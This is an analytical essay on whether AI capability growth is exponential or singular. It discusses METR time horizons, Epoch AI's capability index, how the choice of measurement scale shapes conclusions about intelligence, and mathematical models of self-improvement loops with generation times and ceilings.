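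In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. After the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Nine months later, the figure on METR's harder tasks was 27 hours, close to her original guess. The two sets of tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the 12-hour estimate was too high or that growth slowed after it. It does suggest that forecasts shouldn't change much because of a single model.

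*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis dated 29 November, tests how errors in the human timings affect the results. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. Including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, because most of these errors affect old and new models alike and so shift the trend line without changing its slope.

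ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would change the slope of METR's trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their completion times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. The horizons of recent models, which depend on the harder tasks, would then be longer than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

A more basic problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The estimated difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for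 an AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Leading models crossed the easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes (both on the revised tasks). Part of the rapid growth in those two years may therefore reflect the measurement scale rather than faster progress. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because outside that stretch Fithian's relationship is close to the one METR assumes.

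The evidence best supports a recent doubling time of about three to four months for horizons on checkable software tasks, though any particular model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### What a changing rate does to the exponential model

When the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the per-unit growth rate, k, rose from 0.099 to 0.193 per month, and annual growth rose from 3.3-fold to tenfold. An exponential with one constant rate therefore does not fit the period from 2019 to 2026, but growth sped up, whereas critics of the exponential model expected it to slow.

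There are two simple replacements. The rate may have stepped up once, when reasoning models arrived, and stayed constant since. Or it may rise continuously as AI improves, perhaps because AI now does part of the research. The second possibility would make growth singular if the rate rises as a power of the horizon. As an illustration, suppose the rate went from 0.099 to 0.193 while horizons grew a hundredfold. The returns exponent is then 1 + ln(1.94)/ln(100), or about 1.14. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the three assumptions give these waiting times, in months:

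| Horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Returns exponent of 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| One working year | 44 | 22 | 17 |
| 100 working years | 90 | 46 | 26 |
| Infinite | never | never | 36 |

The choice between the two constant rates matters most at first. It shifts the date of the one-month horizon by nine months, while the choice between a constant and a rising rate shifts it by only about one month. The last column implies an infinite horizon within three years, but a slightly different exponent would give a very different date. The hundredfold growth is only a round figure for illustration, and a model with one measured change of rate can't show that the rate will change again.

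Current data slightly favour the single step. If the rate were still rising, the doubling time in November should have been shorter than the 89 days that METR found in January for models since 2024, but it was about 110 days. The change of tasks makes this comparison rough, and the difference may be noise. METR also found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, which is evidence against the single step. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. Public data may therefore show a second acceleration later than it occurs.

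### Signs of acceleration in the economy

If AI were about to cause a singularity, its effects should eventually appear in the economy as well as in software tests. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus modelled what those effects would be. The outcome depends on how easily computers and other information technology can replace ordinary inputs, above all labour. If they replace labour only partly, its scarcity limits economic growth, however cheap computing becomes. If they replace it well enough, firms use more and more capital in place of workers. Because capital, unlike the workforce, can accumulate without limit in the model, growth then accelerates and capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent.

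If the singularity hypothesis is right, productivity growth should accelerate, capital should take a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Nordhaus applied seven such tests to US data, and five were negative. The two shares were rising as predicted, but so slowly that extrapolating the trends put a singularity on the order of a century away.

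His data predate current AI systems, but the productivity test is still negative on the latest figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

The income figures look more favourable to the hypothesis. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of US domestic income in the same quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the other half includes taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed as well as income from capital. A fall in labour's share can also come from higher profit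 margins or weaker bargaining power. In Nordhaus's model, the fall should come with faster productivity growth, but productivity growth has not sped up.

Steady productivity is compatible with a tenfold yearly increase in time horizons, because a small sector can grow very fast without much effect on total output. Suppose 1 percent of the economy doubles its output every year and the rest grows by 2 percent. Total growth is 3 percent in the first year, under 6 percent in the third and 24 percent in the sixth, so national statistics would give only a few years' warning.

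But that calculation keeps prices fixed. If the price of the fast-growing product halves each time its output doubles, spending on it never exceeds about 1 percent of the total, and the economy continues to grow at about 3 percent a year. Nordhaus therefore also examined whether buyers spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest. METR's measurements of the doubling time for AI capabilities can't show whether this happens, even if they are accurate.

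## Whether the measured quantities track intelligence

METR's time horizons have grown at least exponentially since 2019, while Epoch AI's capability index has risen linearly, with a steeper slope since around 2024. Both measures cover many of the same AI models. The two curves have different shapes because time horizons are measured in hours and the index in points, and intelligence has no agreed scale.

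### Ranking and measuring

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. These numbers give the order of hardness but not the size of the gaps. Laboratory tests find diamond about four times as hard as corundum, but corundum only about twice as hard as topaz. Degrees Celsius have equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Length has equal steps and a true zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

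A ranking is enough to say that one AI system is smarter than another, but measuring exponential growth requires a scale with equal units and a true zero, because a growth rate is each gain divided by the amount already there. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, it grows by a constant 100 percent at each step. If the zero were ten units lower, the same readings would be 11, 12, 14 and 18, and the growth rates would be 9, 17 and 29 percent.

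### The same chess progress on two scales

In his second post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten pointed out that chess programs had improved in a straight line for more than thirty years, although computers had become exponentially faster. He was using Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the difference is d points, the stronger player should expect this share of the points, counting a draw as half:

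1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo system, a player with a 100-point lead is expected to score 64 percent, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. Defining a player's strength as 10^(rating/400) makes the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths, without changing any prediction. Ord regards strength as the more fundamental measure and Elo as its logarithm.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, calculate that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. In terms of strength, that is growth of 24 percent a year:

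| Years of progress | Elo points gained | Strength multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 376 | 9 |
| 20 | 752 | 76 |
| 30 | 1,128 | 661 |

Felten discusses this alternative in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) and accepts that the two scales are mathematically equivalent. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. That makes Elo a convenient way to sort players, but it isn't evidence that adjacent classes always differ by the same amount of intelligence.

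The choice of measure also affects whether progress in image recognition looks exponential. Felten cited the error rate in that task as an example of a clear natural measure when a reader objected that only the order of the players is real. But if errors fall from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, accuracy rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, which looks like a slowdown, while the number of images per mistake rises exponentially, from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

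The same improvement can also look large or small depending on the measure. In tests by the developers of the chess program Stockfish, version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the colours reversed. Yet a 44-point Elo lead means scoring only about 56 percent of the available game points.

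Progress in chess has a ceiling whether it is measured by Elo or by strength, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cited research that put perfect play at a rating of about 3600, and in January 2018 he expected programs to level off within a few years on either scale. According to the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 209 points at the longest time limit between February 2018 and October 2021, but 59 between then and January 2026. Felten's forecast was a little early but broadly right.

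### Exponential computing power, linear gains

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five fields. The table gives the gain that went with ten times as much computing power:

| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 |
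| BP's offshore exploratory drilling | Success rate 43 percentage points higher, after removing the trend over time |

The chess result is solid because the engineers of IBM's Deep Blue had independently estimated a gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. The protein result rests on five data points. The oil result comes from one company, because the data for three others were too sparse or too erratic.

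Thorstad uses these results to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In his view, exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear growth in performance on almost any measure. He asks defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially.

Playing strength is one example. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies strength by four, so strength rises roughly as the 0.6 power of computing power. Economists usually assume this kind of power law, which Thompson and colleagues contrast with their own finding. METR's time horizon, which appeared a year after Thorstad's paper, is another example. Some of the measures in the table also couldn't have grown exponentially for long, because a protein score stops at 100 and a success rate at 100 percent.

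Thorstad's other argument is better. The 25 doublings in transistor numbers between 1972 and 2022 amount to a 33-million-fold increase, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who does, he says, must explain which notion of intelligence makes this true, and why intelligence in that sense would bring the powers the hypothesis predicts. This doesn't show that intelligence grew slowly, because that claim also needs a scale for measuring intelligence. But it's fair to ask this of people who predict machines a thousand times as intelligent as a person, or who assume, as Chalmers does, a steady percentage gain per generation.

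For self-improvement, what matters is how much an abler machine speeds up research. Felten suggested that designing machines may be like playing chess, so that the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. If X stands for the computing power behind the machine, the chess data fit his assumption and two others equally well:

| What better machines do to progress | Growth of X over time t |
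|---|---|
| Speed of improvement proportional to log X (Felten) | About t log t, barely faster than a straight line |
| Speed of improvement proportional to X^0.6 | About t^2.5 |
| Percentage growth rate proportional to X^0.6 | Infinite at a finite date |

Chess ratings can't show which of these is right, because a chess program's rating has no effect on how fast engineers improve the next one. Felten is right that Good's intelligence explosion isn't "unquestionable", but the linear rise in Elo ratings doesn't make it less likely.

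### Two graphs of the same AI models

Epoch AI's index has much in common with Elo. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They assume that a model with capability C, on a test of difficulty D, scores

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula for the chance of success becomes the same equation if C is the logarithm of the model's time horizon and D is the logarithm of the time a person needs. The main difference is that METR gets D by timing people, while Ho and colleagues estimate it from the models' scores.

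The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues find that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the model's capability. This formula accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The best models' capability rose linearly by about 0.55 units a year, which by the formula means that their horizons grew 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months.

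The choice of scale can even change which of two advances was larger:

| Model | Capability | Gain | Time horizon from the formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 0.56 | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.49 | 181 minutes | 151 minutes |

The step from o1-mini to GPT-5 was slightly smaller than the previous step when measured on the capability scale, but almost six times as large when measured in minutes.

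There is little reason to treat either scale as the scale of intelligence. The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary, so percentage differences between models depend on the scale used. On the scale in the table, GPT-5 scores 35 to 46 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version of Claude. On the published index, the difference is 15 percent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Epoch AI accepts that absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but it describes the scale as linear, so that a 10-point jump is in theory equally "impressive" anywhere on it. This follows from the assumed S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as much as a rise from 73 to 88. Ho and colleagues chose that curve mainly for its simplicity, and a curve of another shape would space the models differently.

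Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. The problem is converting hours into intelligence. If hours measured intelligence, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 (just under five hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would have added more intelligence than the whole earlier history of computing. Counted in doublings, the upgrade added 1.3, which seems more reasonable, but on that scale the exponential is a straight line again.

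The hours also depend on whom METR times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would compress the scale. Suppose they needed a minute for a one-minute task but only an hour for an eight-hour task, with the saving rising steadily in between. A doubling time of 3.6 months would then become about 5.4 months, though growth would still be exponential. But Witkin also cites evidence that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Subtracting this time would shorten the short tasks most, which would stretch the scale.

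Even rankings depend on the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues find that Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding test and worse on a test that uses images, while Gemini models do the reverse. Adding more coding tests would therefore raise Claude's ranking. The choice of tests could also exaggerate the acceleration of 2024. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and an index that gives such tests more weight will show those models improving faster. It is unclear how much of the acceleration this explains.

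### Infinities that come from the measure

Ord asks what happens to the different kinds of growth when a measure A is replaced by its logarithm:

| Growth of A | Growth of log A |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Straight line |
| Double exponential | Exponential |
| Hyperbolic, infinite at time 10 | Slower, but also infinite at time 10 |

For the earlier hyperbola with r = 2, the natural logarithm is 2.3 at time 9, 4.6 at time 9.9 and 6.9 at time 9.99. The logarithm grows far more slowly than the hyperbola, but it still passes every finite value before time 10. Taking the logarithm therefore preserves singular growth but may not preserve super-exponential growth. It also changes the returns exponent, which is 1 for an exponential and 0 for its logarithm.

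This works because a quantity and its logarithm either both grow without limit or both stay below some limit. Ord calls such measures "similar". When two measures are not similar, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls in a straight line from 10 percent to zero over ten years:

| Year | Error rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
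| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 9 | 1% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0 | infinite |

The last column is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 10, but the only change in the system that year is that it stops making mistakes. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the equations of 1916 contained an infinity that physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

Weather forecasting shows how the choice of measure can produce an apparent singularity. Thompson and colleagues report that the average error of US three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. A straight line through those two points reaches zero around 2065. If accuracy is measured as one divided by the error, the same trend is hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity that year. But small gaps in the data on current weather will keep the error above zero.

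Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, however long the task. A system could reach that point and still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas. So even if horizons became infinite within three years, as in the earlier calculation, that would not mean infinite intelligence.

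Software efficiency in models of self-improvement may also fail to track intelligence. Ord points out that much recent progress has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Unlimited computing power might not help much with other tasks, so even if efficiency became infinite in a model, AI might not surpass people at everything.

### Which claims survive a change of scale

| Claim | After replacing the measure with its logarithm |
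|---|---|
| One system is better than another | Still true |
| AI passed a given level in a given year | Still true |
| Progress has a ceiling | Still true |
| Growth becomes infinite at a finite date | Still true |
| Growth is exponential | Becomes linear |
| One system is twice as intelligent as another | No longer true in general |
| One advance was larger than another | May be reversed |

Claims about thresholds are the most useful of these, because people can check them without agreeing on a scale. Thompson and colleagues recall that in 1997 Piet Hut, the astrophysicist who rejects singularity forecasts, said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. His forecast was proved wrong in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

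Forecasting when a future threshold will be crossed is harder because the date depends on which curve continues. An exponential in playing strength gives the same date as a straight line in Elo, since they are the same curve on different scales. But a straight line in hours and a straight line in the logarithm of hours are different curves and can give different dates, so choosing between them requires evidence about which one fits.

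The claim that intelligence grows exponentially is neither true nor false until someone specifies a scale for intelligence and justifies that choice. By contrast, doubling computing power per dollar or software efficiency has a definite meaning. A growth model can describe these quantities precisely, but drawing any conclusion about intelligence from it requires separate evidence about what AI systems can do with them.

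## Where models of runaway self-improvement stop applying

Even a model of something measurable, such as software efficiency, fails if extended too far. Models of self-improvement are especially prone to this, because several reach infinity within a few years. A well-known example accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

### The AI 2027 curve

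In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its engineers. The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons at an 80 percent success rate, which they put at 15 minutes in March 2025. They gave a 40 to 45 percent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. They gave most of the remaining probability to an ordinary exponential.

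The first doubling on the superexponential curve takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity around the end of 2028. The curve is a hyperbola with a returns exponent of about 1.15.

Lifland and Jurkovic used the curve only up to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, which was 1.5 months of work for Jurkovic and 10 years for Lifland. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach those horizons, without allowing for AI speeding up research.

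| Time horizon | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doubling time by then on the second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 45 months | 29 months | 7 weeks |
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months | 3.5 weeks |
| Infinite | never | 45 months | zero |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but the superexponential curve crosses them only eight months apart.

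In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal pointed out that the starting level does not affect when the horizon becomes infinite. A horizon of one nanosecond would also become infinite after 45 months. A Reddit user reran the full simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. On the superexponential curve alone, this 60-billion-fold cut delays the 1.5-month horizon by only 15 months, compared with 13 years on the ordinary exponential.

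The forecasters replied that a lower starting level should come with a longer first doubling, because doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable. If we run their curve backwards from 15 minutes, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This answers the nanosecond objection, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the figures for 2025. If each doubling were 5 percent shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and if each were 15 percent shorter, after 30 months. The original model used 10 percent with no margin of error.

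There was little evidence for that figure. Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this because an amateur with good tutorials can often finish a week's job, while a year's job tends to need years of experience. Neither side had measurements. titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. The curves were almost indistinguishable over the data, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

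titotal accepts that a curve used only up to a threshold can be a valid approximation even if it eventually breaks, but asks for evidence that this one is. Stopping at the threshold does give the model a range of validity, of about 10 doublings for Jurkovic and 16 for Lifland. That is more than most singularity forecasts offer, though stating a range does not show that the curve holds across it.

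The measurements since then cover only part of the range. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and November 2026, METR's longest measured horizons at a 50 percent success rate grew about 27-fold. That is between the 22-fold growth that the ordinary exponential implies over 20 months and the 48-fold growth that the superexponential curve implies. METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months also falls between the exponential's constant 4.5 months and the 2.5 months that the superexponential curve had reached by then. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and used a different success rate.

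The forecast dates also moved for reasons unrelated to the curve's shape. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research, and correcting it moved the median date by about nine months. The successor model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the original did, mainly because it modelled AI's contribution to research differently.

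### When a growth law reaches infinity

Growth can outpace every exponential and still stay finite, as Kurzweil's double exponential does. In the AI 2027 curve and the equation dA/dt = kA^r, however, growth that keeps outpacing every exponential also becomes infinite at a finite date, which makes such infinities seem more common than they are. Ord derives the general condition for when growth does this.

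Let dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule for how the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

total time = ∫ dA/f(A)

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at that time; otherwise, A stays finite at every date. The rule f(A) must also stay positive as A grows, since growth stops at any level where f(A) is zero.

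The table starts each law at A = 2 and shows how long successive doublings take. The logarithm is the natural one.

| Growth law | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| dA/dt = A log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | infinite |
| dA/dt = A² | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

When A grows at the rate A log A, its doubling time shrinks towards zero, so A overtakes every exponential. But the doubling time doesn't shrink fast enough for A to become infinite in finite time. The first N doublings take a time of ln(N + 1), which is 4.6 for a hundred doublings and 13.8 for a million, and grows without limit as N increases.

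Ord suggests that the A log A law could arise from a network effect like Kurzweil's, if each AI researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. But small changes to the law would make growth either slower or singular, so this intermediate growth would be a curiosity if smooth equations described self-improvement exactly.

### Why the length of the loop matters

In smooth equations, each improvement speeds up research the moment it occurs. In practice, a person or an AI has to design, train, test and install a new system before it can help with the next one. The time this takes is the generation time. Ord compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back. Steps that short hardly matter, but AI training takes months. Near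 the end of the AI 2027 curve, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which is less time than it takes to train a new system.

Suppose the level of capability, A, starts at 2, and each generation takes six months and adds A² to it. The levels are then 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A rises more than a million-fold in two years but is still finite. The continuous equation with the same rule reaches infinity after three months, before the first generation is complete.

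If each generation takes a fixed amount of time, the total gain by any date is finite, whatever rule sets the gain per generation. Only a finite number of generations fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a smooth equation with a delay, in which an improvement joins the research workforce only after a fixed time. The proof divides the future into blocks as long as the delay. The size of the workforce in each block depends only on the block before. If A was finite throughout the previous block, the workforce is finite in the current one, and A is still finite when the current block ends. The same reasoning applies to every later block. With a delay of three months and the central ratio of 1.386 from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain after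 6.4 months and a trillionfold gain after another 6.4. The proof does not cover systems that also have some instantaneous feedback.

If the generation time shrinks, A can reach infinity at a finite date. Ord's Singularity Theorem shows that, in a loop with separate steps, this happens if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to infinity.

The proof needs no calculus:

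- If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many passes finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date.
- If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many passes there are.
- If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many passes finish by a fixed date. Whatever level anyone names, A passes it before then.

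Suppose the first pass of a loop takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. This loop fails the condition on time because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit: 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, as is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. About 12,000 passes fit into ten years. Even if each pass multiplied A by a million, A would still be finite after those ten years, with about 74,000 digits.

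Suppose the first pass now takes a year and each later pass takes half as long as the one before, while the gains in A are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The times add up to two years but the total gain grows without limit, so A becomes infinite after two years. One minute before the end, the loop has completed 20 passes and A has risen by only 3.6, so the rest of the growth must happen in that last minute. The passes become absurdly short, and the 60th takes less than a ten-billionth of a second, in which light travels less than two centimetres.

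Even very large gains therefore can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Doubling times hide this because they combine the size of each gain with the time it takes. A loop that doubles A every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A every two seconds. If a six-monthly loop multiplies A by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to six weeks, but each generation still takes six months. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, also notes that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next, and that validating improvements may take more work over time, which could make later generations longer.

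### What a shortest possible generation does

Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines can bring the generation time, meaning how long each round of improvement takes, arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But designing a better way to train the underlying model takes months, and replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades.

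The fastest loop determines the rate of progress only briefly, because it improves only a small part of the system. Suppose an agent can make any given model at most 20 percent better by rewriting the scaffold, while a new model arrives every four months and is twice as good as the last. The agent may gain the 20 percent within an hour, but it then has to wait for the next model. In the long run, ability doubles every four months with or without the fast loop.

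Once generation times reach their minimum, the shape of growth depends on how the gain changes from one generation to the next. In this table, A is 100 when the generation time reaches its minimum of one month.

| Gain per pass | Shape of growth | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 units | Straight line | 220 | 340 |
| Always 10% | Exponential | 314 | 985 |
| 10%, then 11%, then 12% and so on | Super-exponential | 561 | about 10,300 |

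A minimum generation time always prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, but it ends super-exponential growth only if the percentage gain per generation stops rising. Ord finds a constant percentage quite plausible. This is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which leads to exponential growth here because the generations no longer get shorter.

### Ceilings

A rise in A can also run out of room. Ord lists several levels at which it might stop:

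| Ceiling | Why progress could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn facts, and could not predict chaotic events far ahead |
| Physical resources | The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow |
| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may use its computing power poorly |
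| Training data | Much human skill depends on context or on things that nobody has put into words |
| The starting system | The first AI in the loop may be unable to get past some early obstacle |

The ceiling on what neural networks can do could be far below the ceiling set by physics, so a company might reach the first and then wait years for a better method. An intelligence explosion could therefore end with AI that is much better than people at research but far from perfect. Two explosions that began from different systems could also end at different levels.

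Limits on money, chips and research labour would slow the growth in AI capability before any of these stopped it. People might also slow it deliberately. Li and colleagues calculate what would happen if a company moved part of its AI workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the point at which their equation reaches infinity. The share would have to rise with capability to make growth exponential instead of singular. At the central estimates, it would need to be 47 percent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as capable.

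### Four phases, and how much growth comes before the bend

Ord combines the minimum generation time and the ceiling into a possible history:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generations reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace.
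4. AI nears a ceiling and levels off.

A hyperbola could fit much of the second phase but would stop applying in the third. How much AI improves before then depends on how short generations can get. Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. If there were no minimum length for a generation, A would become infinite after 60 months.

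| Shortest possible generation | Growth while generations get shorter | Time this takes | Growth in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 128-fold | 47 months | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 56 months | 4,096-fold |
| 1 week | 262,144-fold | 59 months | more than a quadrillion-fold |

If the minimum generation time is three months, the singular model stops applying before A has grown a thousandfold. If it is a week, the model holds over a range wide enough for most definitions of a singularity, and growth would probably reach a limit in the year after that. Nobody has measured the minimum for AI development. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, which would at least show whether these are falling.

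A distant ceiling is a weak objection to a hyperbolic forecast, much weaker than a long minimum generation time. The earlier hyperbola starts at 1 and becomes infinite at time 10. If we add a ceiling of 1,000 by multiplying its growth rate by (1 − A/1,000), A reaches 100 at time 9.95, compared with 9.9 without the ceiling, and 500 at time 10.05. A no longer becomes infinite, but time 10 is still an excellent forecast of when most of the rise happens.

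### Why past growth can't settle the matter

Measurements can't show in advance whether growth is singular, because that depends on how A grows at every higher level. Suppose A follows dA/dt = kA^1.15 up to one million and dA/dt is proportional to A above that. Measurements below a million would give a returns exponent of 1.15, but A would never become infinite. If the exponent were instead 0.9 up to a million and 1.15 above it, A would become infinite in finite time, even though measurements below a million would give an exponent less than 1.

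Rising growth rates do not prove that growth is singular, meaning that it becomes infinite in finite time. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at any given time. A returns exponent above 1 over some range is still evidence for singular growth, and one below 1 is evidence against it. Ord would also consider evidence on how the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall.

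Merely telling acceleration from a steady exponential can take a long time. Li and colleagues analyse an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the exact rate of improvement at the start. The observer must decide whether improvements are arriving at a constant rate or at one that rises by a known percentage with each improvement. Their formula, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, gives very different answers for different sizes of improvement:

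| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed to decide | Share of the expected time to infinity still left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | about 60% |
| 100% | 8 or 9 | about 10% |

If AI advances through a few large steps, most of the expected time has passed before the observer can be confident. Real observers face a harder task because they do not know the starting rate or the size of the increase. The test also assumes that an acceleration will continue to infinity, so it cannot show whether there is a minimum generation time that the loop has yet to reach.

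Even if we knew that growth was singular, the date would still be very uncertain. One estimate of the ratio between the returns to research labour and the rising difficulty of ideas has a 90 percent interval from 0.727 to 2.094. For illustration, Li and colleagues assume that AI software now doubles about every 4.5 months. The ratio has a 74 percent chance of being above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average time is infinite, because the wait grows without limit as the ratio gets close to 1.

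### Dangerous growth without an infinity

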